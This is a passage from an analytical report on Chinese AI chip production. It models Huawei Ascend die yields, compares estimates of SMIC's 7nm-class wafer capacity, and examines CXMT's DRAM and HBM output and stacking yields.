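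Huawei gets about 60 percent more total computing power from each wafer with the smaller dies. Computing power per square millimetre is almost the same for both die sizes, so the gain comes from wasting less of the wafer. The advantage falls to about 35 percent if the defect density halves and rises to about 135 percent if it doubles, so smaller dies are most useful to a company with a poor process. These figures leave out packaging losses and the wafers needed for the separate input/output dies that the 950 appears to contain.

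Smaller dies help only if Huawei tests them before packaging. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, a single 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 33 percent. A 400-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 57 percent, so two untested dies would both work only 33 percent of the time (57 percent of 57 percent). Testing lets Huawei discard the bad dies and pair only good ones.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations draws a broader conclusion from the same change. McGuire argues that a new chip less powerful than its predecessor could mean that SMIC was struggling to make AI chips and that TSMC had made most or even all of the 910B and 910C dies. The yield model supports the first part, since Huawei would gain much less from smaller dies on a process with as few defects as TSMC's, but it can't show who made the older dies.

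Huawei may not be able to keep its chips this small. It plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. Larger dies would lower yield again, and more dies per package would increase packaging losses.

### Reported yields for Ascend chips

The first widely reported yield for Huawei's 910B was 20 percent. Asia Financial's *Four of five Huawei AI chips defective as US sanctions bite* repeated the figure from TrendForce by June 2024 and added that frequent equipment failures had slowed production. Tom's Hardware doubted that the yield was so low, because production would make no financial sense, and suggested that the original reporter might have misunderstood the number. According to DIGITIMES, press reports in September 2024 gave yields of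 50 percent for the 910B and 20 percent for the 910C.

In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips from 20 percent a year earlier to almost 40 percent, and was aiming for 60 percent. The improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025).

Several later yield estimates were lower. CSIS's March 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gave a yield of about 20 percent for fully functional 7nm chips from SMIC, according to Wccftech's summary. In May, the bank Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30 percent, TechNode reported. Morgan Stanley expected the yield of SMIC's AI chips to reach 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

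The Poisson formula can be reversed to find the defect density that each yield implies. The last column assumes a 665-square-millimetre die and a yield that excludes packaging:

| Date | Chip | Reported yield | Origin | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2024 | 910B | 20% | TrendForce | 0.24 |
| September 2024 | 910B | 50% | press reports | 0.10 |
| September 2024 | 910C | 20% | press reports | 0.24 |
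| February 2025 | latest Ascend chips | almost 40% | Financial Times | 0.14 |
| March 2025 | SMIC 7nm, fully functional | about 20% | CSIS | 0.24 |
| May 2025 | 910C | about 30% | Mizuho | 0.18 |
| 2025, forecast for year-end | SMIC AI chips | 30% | Morgan Stanley | 0.18 |

All the implied defect densities lie between half and double the 0.14 estimate, and the Financial Times figure matches it almost exactly. Huawei's 60 percent yield target implies 0.08, close to Patel and colleagues' figure for TSMC.

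This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the reports may not describe SMIC's dies. Epoch AI notes that a teardown found TSMC-made dies in the 910C. If most 910Cs used such dies, their reported yield would mainly reflect TSMC's process or Huawei's packaging. The process used for the 910B is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* attributes the 910B's compute die to N+1, SMIC's first 7nm-class process, while the outlet's article on bad yields attributes it to the second generation.

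Different definitions could also explain the largest conflict, between the Financial Times' figure of 40 percent in February 2025 and CSIS's 20 percent in March. CSIS's sources may have counted only flawless dies and the Financial Times' sources all usable ones, in which case both reports could be accurate. If identical cores fill 60 percent of the die, and Huawei can still sell a chip with one defect in that area by switching off a core, then about 39 percent of dies would be saleable when 20 percent are flawless. The 60 percent is only an assumption, chosen to illustrate the effect.

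The two figures from September 2024 may also be compatible. If half of all 910B dies worked and Huawei paired them without testing, a quarter of the pairs would work. If packaging then ruined 25 percent of those, about 19 percent of 910Cs would work, close to the reported 20 percent. But pairing dies without testing them would be an expensive mistake, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Reported yields for 5nm-class chips

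The figures for SMIC's 5nm-class process are much less useful. A 2025 Korean press report, reposted on SemiWiki, put the expected yield at around 30 percent. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres wrote of yields "as low as 20 percent". Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster* reports an online tipster's claim of 60 to 70 percent, but it also quotes a second tipster whose source called that claim invented.

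None of these reports gives the size of the die. A 20 percent yield would imply 0.24 defects per square centimetre on a 665-square-millimetre die but 1.15 on a 140-square-millimetre phone chip. The lower defect rate would mean a workable process, and the higher rate a very poor one. SMIC has no true 5nm process in production, so the reports describe either trials or its N+3 process under another name.

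### Whether N+3 can make data-centre chips

On 17 March 2026, TechInsights concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. It argued that yields would be low on dies much larger than those in phones, because of DUV's limits and the newness of the process. It added that China might continue out of national pride, without commercial success.

Later events cast doubt on this. Three days later, Huawei launched an accelerator card with the Ascend 950PR, the first version of the 950, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. Epoch AI, which expects both the 950 and the 960 to use N+3, reports that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The next-generation Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the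 state newspaper Global Times.

TechInsights also qualified its own view in May, stating in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies with advanced packaging would give Chinese companies reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability. Huawei had already taken that approach with the 950.

Mass production doesn't prove that yields are good, since Huawei and the state may accept losses that other companies would not. The new card delivers 1.56 petaflops at 4-bit precision, while Epoch AI lists 2 petaflops for the 950PR, which may point to a yield problem. Huawei may be selling dies with disabled cores or lower clock speeds, though limits on the card's power or cooling would also reduce performance.

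In the model, if N+3 had 0.40 defects per square centimetre, almost three times the N+2 estimate, only 20 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. A wafer would still provide about 29 good dies, nearly as many as with the larger die at a defect density of 0.14. TechInsights' March argument is therefore strong for very large dies on N+3, but it doesn't rule out data-centre chips built from smaller ones.

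### Can China print millions of AI dies in 2026?

At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 10,000 wafers yield about 320,000 good dies of 665 square millimetres or 820,000 of 400 square millimetres. Doubling the defect density reduces these totals to about 120,000 and 470,000.

These numbers can test a central claim of Fedasiuk and Torres' American Enterprise Institute report, that China's scanners can almost certainly turn out millions of advanced logic dies this year. They give Huawei's target for the year as 1.6 million dies. The table shows how many wafers that would take. Its last column compares the monthly average with the 45,000 wspm that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity at the end of 2025:

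| Die and defects per cm² | Wafers for 1.6 million good dies | Average wspm | Share of 45,000 wspm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm², 0.14 | 20,000 | 1,600 | 4% |
| 400 mm², 0.28 | 34,000 | 2,800 | 6% |
| 665 mm², 0.14 | 50,000 | 4,200 | 9% |
| 665 mm², 0.28 | 130,000 | 11,000 | 25% |

Even with the larger die and the higher defect density, Huawei would need only a quarter of that capacity, so the claim holds easily. Morgan Stanley, a more pessimistic source, expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips. At a 30 percent yield and 80 large dies per wafer, a year of that production would give about 2 million good dies, which also supports the claim.

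SemiAnalysis wrote that 20,000 wspm would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right for the 910C's dies, because 20,000 wafers would provide only 1.6 million even if every die worked, and about 640,000 good ones at 0.14 defects per square centimetre. The firm probably meant millions per year, since it estimated SMIC's whole advanced capacity at tens of millions per year. At 45,000 wspm, the model gives about 17 million good dies per year.

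Fedasiuk and Torres' claim is little help in estimating how many scanners China needs, because a few would be enough to meet it. At 34 immersion passes per wafer, one scanner supports about 3,500 wspm, so one or two could handle the 1.6 million dies in every case in the table except the worst, which would take about three. China could have met that target without most of the roughly 90 immersion scanners it bought in 2024. The claim also covers only logic dies. Each accelerator needs two of them, enough memory and successful packaging. With packaging losses of 25 percent, 1.6 million good dies would make at most 600,000 accelerators.

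## Estimates of China's 7nm and 5nm-class logic capacity

Estimates of how many 7nm-class wafers China can already make differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of the year. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the whole country's output below 20,000 a month. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources also described a goal of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some of them said Beijing wanted another 500,000 by 2030.

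Two investment banks have also published figures. UBS based its numbers on "industry discussions", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Goldman Sachs made a ten-year projection in August 2026, and *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (Kim, 2026) gives the projection's main assumptions.

| Estimate | Date | Coverage | Wafers per month | Kind of figure |
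|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | installed capacity, forecast |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | China, 7nm and 5nm-class | fewer than 20,000 | current output |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | China, 7nm and 5nm-class | 100,000 within one to two years, 500,000 more by 2030 | targets |
| UBS | early 2026 | China, "advanced" fabs | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 in 2026 | total capacity or yearly additions |
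| UBS | early 2026 | China, "advanced" fabs | 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 | target |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 30,000–50,000 more each year to 2031, then 20,000 more each year to 2035 | added capacity, forecast |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | China, 7nm and below | 410,000 in 2035 | supply, probably after yield losses |

For now, "7nm and below" and "7nm and 5nm-class" both mean 7nm-class chips in practice.

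The figures for 2027 are closer together than those for today. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have 80,000 wspm in 2027, and the target Nikkei reports for the whole country is 100,000 wspm between early 2027 and early 2028. China would have to roughly double its current capacity to reach that target if SemiAnalysis' estimate of today's capacity is right, or increase it fivefold if Nikkei's is.

The target for 2030 is much higher, at a total of 600,000 advanced wafers a month, almost half of the 1.3 million that TSMC now processes at all nodes, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

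### Why the starting points differ

Idle capacity is unlikely to explain the gap between SemiAnalysis's estimate and Nikkei's. SemiAnalysis counts installed capacity, while Nikkei may count only the wafers that fabs process, but for both to be right, SMIC would have had to leave at least 25,000 wspm of advanced capacity idle. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) gives a capacity of more than a million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month and an average utilisation of 93.5 percent. Since SMIC counts each 300mm wafer as 2.25 200mm wafers, its total capacity was about 450,000 wspm in 300mm wafers, of which about 29,000 was idle. Most of that idle capacity would have had to be on the advanced lines, where SMIC can't meet demand.

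Timing explains little of the gap either. SMIC takes about six months to process an advanced wafer, so it started the wafers it finished in February 2026 around August 2025. If Nikkei counted finished wafers, its figure would reflect capacity in August. But capacity would then have had to more than double by December to match SemiAnalysis' forecast.

Yield could explain the whole difference. If SMIC started 45,000 wafers a month, a yield below 44 percent would leave fewer than 20,000 wafers' worth of working chips, and most reported yields for Ascend chips are lower than that. But newspapers rarely adjust wafer counts for yield, and nothing in TrendForce's summary suggests that Nikkei did.

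A simpler explanation is that some of SMIC's lines can make 7nm-class chips but also make 14nm ones, since the two processes share many tools. An analyst estimating capacity from equipment might count such a line as 7nm capacity even while it makes other chips. The lines could then be as busy as SMIC's utilisation suggests while producing fewer than 20,000 7nm-class wafers a month.

Phone sales are also more consistent with a low figure for actual 7nm-class production. Subtracting the 7,000 wafers a month that Morgan Stanley expected to go mainly to Ascend chips from SemiAnalysis' 45,000 leaves 38,000. If these all carried phone processors, at about 370 good dies per wafer, they would supply about 170 million phones a year, far more than Huawei sells. A total of 20,000 wafers a month would leave 13,000, enough for about 58 million phones a year, which is more plausible. The comparison is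 rough, because 45,000 was a year-end figure and SMIC also makes advanced chips for other companies, such as the AI chip designer Cambricon.

SMIC therefore probably had the tools for about 40,000 wspm at the end of 2025 but used perhaps half of that capacity for 7nm-class chips. The share has probably risen since. By July 2026, 15 chipmakers were competing for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*), so SMIC has good reason to move its most capable lines to those chips.

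### What UBS counted

UBS wrote that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. These figures could be total capacity or the capacity added each year. If they are totals, they closely match SemiAnalysis' estimates of 45,000 for 2025 and 60,000 for 2026. But China would then have to add capacity for about 100,000 wafers a month in 2027 alone to reach the target of 150,000 to 160,000 that UBS gives for the end of that year.

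If the figures are additions, the target looks less abrupt. Fabs would add 80,000 to 110,000 wspm over 2025 and 2026, leaving at most 40,000 to 80,000 for 2027. The word "expansion" also fits this reading better.

If UBS meant additions, China would have more than 80,000 wspm of advanced capacity by the end of 2026, well above SemiAnalysis' 60,000 for SMIC. UBS may be using "advanced" more broadly. Tom's Hardware takes the UBS figures to cover everything from 28nm and 22nm down, and concludes that SMIC's 7nm-class output must be considerably lower. On that definition, the figures are only an upper limit for 7nm-class capacity and shouldn't count as independent support for SemiAnalysis' estimate.

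### Goldman Sachs' projection to 2035

Goldman expects China's supply of wafers at 7nm and below to grow by an average of 46 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, and demand by 17 percent. Over ten years, supply would grow 44-fold and demand almost fivefold:

$$1.46^{10} \approx 44 \qquad 1.17^{10} \approx 4.8$$

Goldman puts demand in 2035 at 619,000 wafers a month and supply at 410,000, a shortage of 34 percent. Working backwards from those totals gives demand of about 129,000 and supply of 9,300 in 2025, a shortage of 93 percent. This is close to the 92 percent that Caixin Global (2026) reports from Goldman.

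Goldman's figure of 9,300 wafers a month is less than half of Nikkei's upper limit and about a fifth of SemiAnalysis' figure, probably because Goldman subtracts the chips that don't work. Kim attributes the growth in supply partly to better yields, which wouldn't affect a count of wafers started. Goldman assumes that SMIC's yield on advanced chips will rise from 23 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent in 2035. If the 2026 yield also applied in 2025, getting 9,300 wafers' worth of working chips a month would have required SMIC to start about 40,000 wafers, which is close to SemiAnalysis' estimate.

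On this reading, the 44-fold growth has two parts:

| | 2025 | 2035 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply after yield losses (wafers per month) | 9,300 | 410,000 | 44-fold |
| Yield | 23% | 75% | 3.3-fold |
| Implied wafer starts per month | 40,000 | 547,000 | 13.5-fold |

Wafer starts would grow by about 30 percent a year, well below 46 percent. The rest of the growth depends on SMIC making far fewer defective chips. In the Poisson model, a yield of 23 percent on a 400-square-millimetre die, the size in the Ascend 950, implies 0.37 defects per square centimetre. A yield of 75 percent implies 0.07, roughly what Patel and colleagues estimated for TSMC's N5 and N6 processes in 2023. If Goldman's yields are for dies of that size, it expects SMIC to take until 2035 to roughly match TSMC's estimated defect density.

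SMIC's expansion wouldn't be enough by itself. If it added 30,000 to 50,000 wspm a year through 2031 and 20,000 a year after that, its capacity would grow from 40,000 wspm to between 300,000 and 420,000 in 2035. Other companies would have to start another 125,000 to 250,000 wafers a month, although none had a 7nm line in volume production in 2025. If the 410,000 is instead a count of wafers started, SMIC could supply most or all of it. But capacity would then have had to grow at least fourfold in 2026 alone, from 9,300 wspm to about 40,000 or more.

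Goldman appears to expect China to keep importing chipmaking tools. 东方财富网's *高盛上调预测* (2026) reports that the bank expects China to spend $53 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2027 and Chinese suppliers' share of the market to rise from 26 percent in 2025 to 38 percent in 2028. Foreign companies would still have 62 percent. Goldman thinks Chinese toolmakers are moving beyond etching and deposition into inspection and ion implantation, which embeds atoms in the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Lithography remains the weak point, and Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026) reports that Chinese foundries still rely on ASML for advanced DUV machines.

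By the capacity equation, Goldman's total of 547,000 wspm would take about 160 immersion scanners at 34 passes per wafer. China already has more than that, but most of its scanners make other chips. If every wafer were 5nm-class and took 80 passes, production would take about 370 scanners, more than China has. Goldman's total therefore depends heavily on which processes SMIC uses by 2035, as well as on imports.

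A lack of money is unlikely to limit China's advanced chip capacity. Goldman expects investment by China's whole chip industry to reach $82 billion in 2030, 79 percent above its forecast from a year earlier.

### HLMC and Huawei's fabs

HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group, is the closest to becoming a second commercial producer. According to *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn, the company began research on 7nm chips at its Fab 6 in 2025. It planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and further expansion after that. The Chinese chip designer Biren was using the line to make a first prototype of one of its AI processors.

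HLMC received help from Chinese toolmakers, including Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Chinese scanners are only good enough for about 28nm, so the line may use older ASML machines, according to heise. At 34 passes per wafer, even 5,000 wafer starts per month would need only one or two immersion scanners. Hua Hong's listed arm plans to buy a controlling stake in HLMC and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) for upgrades and research at HLMC.

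A licence for SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes would explain how HLMC could plan production so soon after it began research. heise calls it plausible that HLMC is adopting SMIC's 7nm process, but offers no evidence of a licence. A licence would matter more than the first few thousand wafers because HLMC could skip much of SMIC's trial and error, and customers could move designs between the two companies with fewer changes.

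Huawei's own network could become much larger, but most of what sources describe is still development work. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reports that Huawei's fabs combined could outproduce SMIC in 2026. Nikkei gave a more modest account in February 2026, describing PengXinWei (PXW) as a centre for Huawei's chip research and pilot lines and reporting that Dongguan Guangmao Technologies is aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm.

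In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry. This suggests that no Huawei-linked fab was yet selling 7nm-class capacity to other companies. It doesn't rule out a fab that makes 7nm-class chips only for Huawei, since that wouldn't be a foundry in the usual sense.

Huawei's spending allows a rough estimate of these fabs' capacity. SemiAnalysis puts its tool purchases at more than $9 billion, including some tools bought to take apart and copy. SMIC has recently invested about $5.9 billion a year and expects to add about 40,000 wspm in 2026. At the same cost per unit of capacity, $9 billion would buy about 60,000 wspm. 7nm-class capacity would be considerably lower, because SMIC's additions include older processes that need fewer tools per wafer.

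### Can SMIC add capacity fast enough?

The faster forecasts would be hard to meet under SMIC's expansion plans. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts in early 2026 that monthly capacity would grow by about 40,000 300mm wafers over the year, Tom's Hardware reports. That figure covers all of SMIC's processes. SemiAnalysis' forecast would require 15,000 of the 40,000 to go to advanced chips. Goldman's would require 30,000 to 50,000, the upper end of which exceeds SMIC's entire planned increase. To reach Nikkei's target of 100,000 by itself, SMIC would have to devote all of its new capacity to advanced chips for two years.

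SMIC has been expanding at about the planned pace. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports that its capacity rose from 1.097 million to 1.117 million 200mm equivalents a month between the second and third quarters. That is an increase of about 9,000 wspm in 300mm wafers, or 36,000 wspm over a year at the same rate.

Zhao also said SMIC had bought some important tools before it could get the accompanying equipment, so those tools might not form complete production lines in 2026. This supports the view that scanners aren't the main constraint. In November, he said some equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). A tool with that lead time, ordered when Nikkei described the 100,000-wafer target, would arrive just as the target's two-year deadline expired.

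SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which left about 13,000 wspm idle across the whole company. To increase its advanced output by more than that, it has to build new lines or take capacity away from other chips.

### What SMIC's sales show about advanced chips

SMIC's revenue was $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 34 percent more than a year earlier, and the company expects more than $12 billion for 2026, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*, a Thai news report. Its 2025 revenue was $9.33 billion. About two thirds of the increase in quarterly revenue came from selling more wafers, and the rest from higher average revenue per wafer.

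The AI orders that SMIC talks about are mostly for chips that support AI processors, not for accelerators. Zhao named power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers as the AI-related products whose sales had beaten expectations (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Fabs usually make these chips with older processes. SMIC has moved capacity to them from phone and consumer chips, according to a note from the broker Everbright Securities (付 and 王, 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*). Strong AI demand at SMIC is therefore poor evidence of growth at 7nm.

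SMIC breaks down its revenue by region, application and wafer size, but not by process node. The breakdown by application sets only a loose limit on advanced output. In the third quarter, phones accounted for 14.3 percent of wafer revenue and computers and tablets for 18.3 percent, together about $1 billion.

Suppose, for illustration, that SMIC charges $10,000 for a 7nm-class wafer. Even if all the revenue in both categories came from such wafers, SMIC would have sold about 33,000 a month. For the same revenue to cover 60,000 a month, the price would have to be about $5,500. SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2026 therefore looks high as a measure of wafers sold, though it may be right about installed capacity. However, SMIC has no category for data centres, so it may record AI accelerators under consumer electronics, its largest category, or under another heading.

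Revenue forecasts also conflict with Goldman's view of SMIC's expansion. The broker Caitong Securities expects SMIC's revenue to grow by $2.3 billion in 2027 and $1.5 billion in 2028 (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*). At $10,000 per wafer, an extra 30,000 to 50,000 wspm would bring in $3.6 billion to $6 billion a year once the lines were full. Either Caitong expects a much slower expansion at 7nm, or advanced wafers sell for much less, or some of the new capacity will belong to companies whose revenue SMIC doesn't count as its own.

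SMIC does invest heavily in such companies. In the second and third quarters of 2026 it put $2.26 billion into associates, firms in which it holds a stake without controlling them, compared with $2.93 billion of its own capital spending. It didn't name the recipients. Some of its associates are investment funds, so little of the money may be going into new fabs. But if part of it is paying for advanced production lines, wafers from those lines won't appear in SMIC's capacity, utilisation or sales figures.

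## DRAM and high-bandwidth memory capacity

China makes far more DRAM than advanced logic. CXMT alone had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, roughly six times SemiAnalysis' figure for SMIC's 7nm-class lines. Only about 2 percent of that capacity made the HBM that AI accelerators need. The number of accelerators CXMT can supply with memory therefore depends mainly on how many wafers it uses for HBM and how many of the finished stacks work.

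### DRAM generations and EUV

Once half-pitches fell below 20nm, DRAM makers stopped naming their processes after exact dimensions. They called the next generations 1x, 1y and 1z, then 1a, 1b and 1c. The "1" stands for a half-pitch between 10 and 20nm, and each new letter usually means a reduction of a nanometre or two. The figures below are typical, since each company's dimensions differ slightly:

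| Generation | Typical half-pitch | Leading makers using EUV | Nearest CXMT process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 18–19nm | none | third generation (G3) |
| 1y | about 17nm | none | – |
| 1z | 15–16nm | Samsung, for some products | fourth generation (G4) |
| 1a | about 14nm | Samsung and SK Hynix | fifth generation (G5) |
| 1b | 12–13nm | Samsung and SK Hynix | – |
| 1c | 11–12nm | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | – |

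Double patterning with an immersion scanner reaches a half-pitch of 19 or 20nm, with a theoretical limit just under 18nm. From the 1y DRAM generation onwards, a fab without EUV therefore needs quadruple patterning for its densest layers. Quadruple patterning suits DRAM better than logic because a memory array is a regular grid that needs fewer irregular cuts.

The American company Micron made both 1a and 1b DRAM without EUV, so CXMT could in principle do the same. Micron's Korean rivals adopted EUV earlier, partly to save steps on the layers that are not simple grids.

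### CXMT's processes and the export threshold

CXMT's draft prospectus, filed in December 2025, shows that the company skipped the second generation of its manufacturing process. It lists a first generation that CXMT no longer uses, a third and a fourth in production, and a fifth in development.

*China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*, from TechInsights, reported that a memory module sold under the Gloway brand contained chips made with CXMT's fourth-generation process, G4. According to TechPowerUp, TechInsights classed the process as 16nm and found that its memory cells were 20 percent smaller than G3's. A 16-gigabit die measured 67 square millimetres, a density of 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. TechPowerUp put CXMT about three years behind the leading makers.

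The American controls of 2022 counted DRAM as advanced at a half-pitch of 18nm or less, which is almost exactly the smallest that immersion double patterning can produce. A 2023 change in the method of calculation took CXMT's older 18nm process outside the controls, but G4 is clearly below the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security later replaced half-pitch with limits on cell area and density, and in January 2025 it set the density limit at 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, which G4 exceeds.

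Crossing the threshold doesn't stop CXMT from making a chip, but suppliers then need a licence to send American items to the fab. CXMT is not on the Entity List, and SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that it could still buy leading tools for HBM's vertical connections from Japanese suppliers.

CXMT announced mass production of G5 on 20 September 2026. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (Zhang and Tao, 2026) reports that G5 uses quadruple patterning to reach a half-pitch of 11.95nm in the active areas, the strips of silicon that contain the transistors. The strips are therefore about 24nm apart, and the scanner only has to print mandrels at four times that spacing, about 96nm, which is easy for an immersion machine.

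G5's half-pitch would fit the 1b generation, but *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, June 2026) classes the process as equivalent to 1a. The tightest half-pitch is only a rough guide to density, because much of a DRAM die is circuitry outside the memory array.

CXMT says G5 gives at least 50 percent more dies per wafer than G4. *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production* (Nordqvist, 2026) specifies that these are gross dies, counted before testing, and that the comparison assumes an 8-gigabit die. The gain in working dies could be much smaller if G5 has a lower yield. If 80 percent of G4 dies work, G5 needs a yield of about 53 percent to match G4's output of good dies per wafer. According to DIGITIMES, TechInsights had expected only sample production in the second half of 2026 and had warned of yield problems without EUV.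 CXMT beat that schedule but has not published its yield.

### CXMT's capacity

CXMT had capacity for about 40,000 wspm in 2020. Wang and colleagues expect 350,000 by the end of 2026, compared with 720,000 at Samsung, 595,000 at SK Hynix and 385,000 at Micron. Other forecasts differ on how fast CXMT will grow:

| Forecast | End of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 300,000 | 257,000 | – | – | 490,000 |
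| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | 265,000 | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 | – |
| Epoch AI, citing analysts | – | – | – | – | about 1 million |

SemiAnalysis' older figures appear to show a decline in 2026, probably because the first figure measures capacity and the second measures production. The newer forecast starts lower but reaches 500,000 two years before the older one reaches 490,000. The last row triples the 350,000 forecast for the end of 2026, based on Epoch AI's statement that analysts expect capacity to triple by 2030.

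The draft prospectus confirms that CXMT has three 300mm fabs in Hefei and Beijing. Its main text doesn't give their capacity in wafers, but other data in the prospectus indicate the trend. CXMT's spending on silicon wafers for production rose by 31 percent between 2022 and 2024 while the price it paid fell by a third, so it bought about twice as many wafers. Its electricity use grew 2.3-fold over the same period. Utilisation rose from 85 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in the first half of 2025, which leaves little idle capacity, so further growth has to come from new lines or denser chips.

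CXMT's spending on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets rose from 43.7 billion yuan in 2023 to 71.2 billion yuan ($10 billion) in 2024, then slowed to 24.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. This fits SemiAnalysis' report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List. CXMT's prospectus also shows that Changxin Jidian, which the House Select Committee on the CCP described as a separate buyer with the same ultimate owner, has been a CXMT subsidiary since 2022.

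Counting wafers overstates CXMT's share of the world's memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT had about 13 percent of global DRAM wafer capacity in 2025 but shipped only 9 percent of the bits, because its rivals fit more memory on each wafer. Moving production lines from G4 to G5 would narrow that gap without adding wafers.

### How HBM is made

An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes signals between the memory and the processor. The DRAM fab etches deep, narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections that carry signals and power through the stack. The fab also tests the dies and marks the bad ones.

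A packaging line then glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds the back of the wafer until only tens of micrometres of silicon remain, which exposes the ends of the TSVs. It cuts out the good dies, stacks them on the base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps. It then fills the gaps with an insulating material and tests the stack. Thin dies can warp or crack, bumps can fail to connect, and heat can stress the joints. Each problem gets worse as the stack gets taller.

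China can buy many of the tools for this work. Epoch AI lists no export controls on tools for cutting dies or temporarily bonding wafers, and few on grinding tools. Deposition tools for TSVs are controlled, as are TSV etching tools from the American company Lam Research, but Tokyo Electron's TSV etching tools are not. The controls also cover advanced machines for bonding dies with heat and pressure, though SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies could use older machines at lower speed without adding much cost. CXMT can also outsource the stacking to Chinese packaging companies such as Tongfu.

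### How losses compound in a stack

One bad layer usually ruins the whole stack. If each layer has the same probability y of surviving thinning and bonding, the yield of a stack with n layers is:

$$Y = y^n$$

| Success rate per layer | 8-high stack | 12-high stack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 59% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

The third row corresponds to Wang and colleagues' estimate for CXMT's 8-high HBM3, the fourth generation of HBM products. They assume that 35 percent of the DRAM dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks built from working dies also work, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. They inferred these assumptions partly from CXMT's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025, and CXMT has confirmed neither.

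At a 35% yield, CXMT must test dies before stacking them. If it stacked eight untested dies, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.35⁸, or about one in 4,400.

On these figures, CXMT has to print about 33 DRAM dies for every working 8-high stack. With the same success rate per layer, a 12-high stack would take about 59. It would hold 50 percent more memory but use 79 percent more silicon.

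By Wang and colleagues' figures, CXMT loses more HBM output in the DRAM fab, where 65 percent of the dies fail, than in stacking, which they call the major obstacle. Raising the die yield from 35 to 70 percent would double output, while perfect stacking would raise it by only 43 percent. Stacking matters more for 12-high products, which CXMT finds even harder to make.

### Wafers devoted to HBM

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to shift wafers to HBM quickly:

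| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

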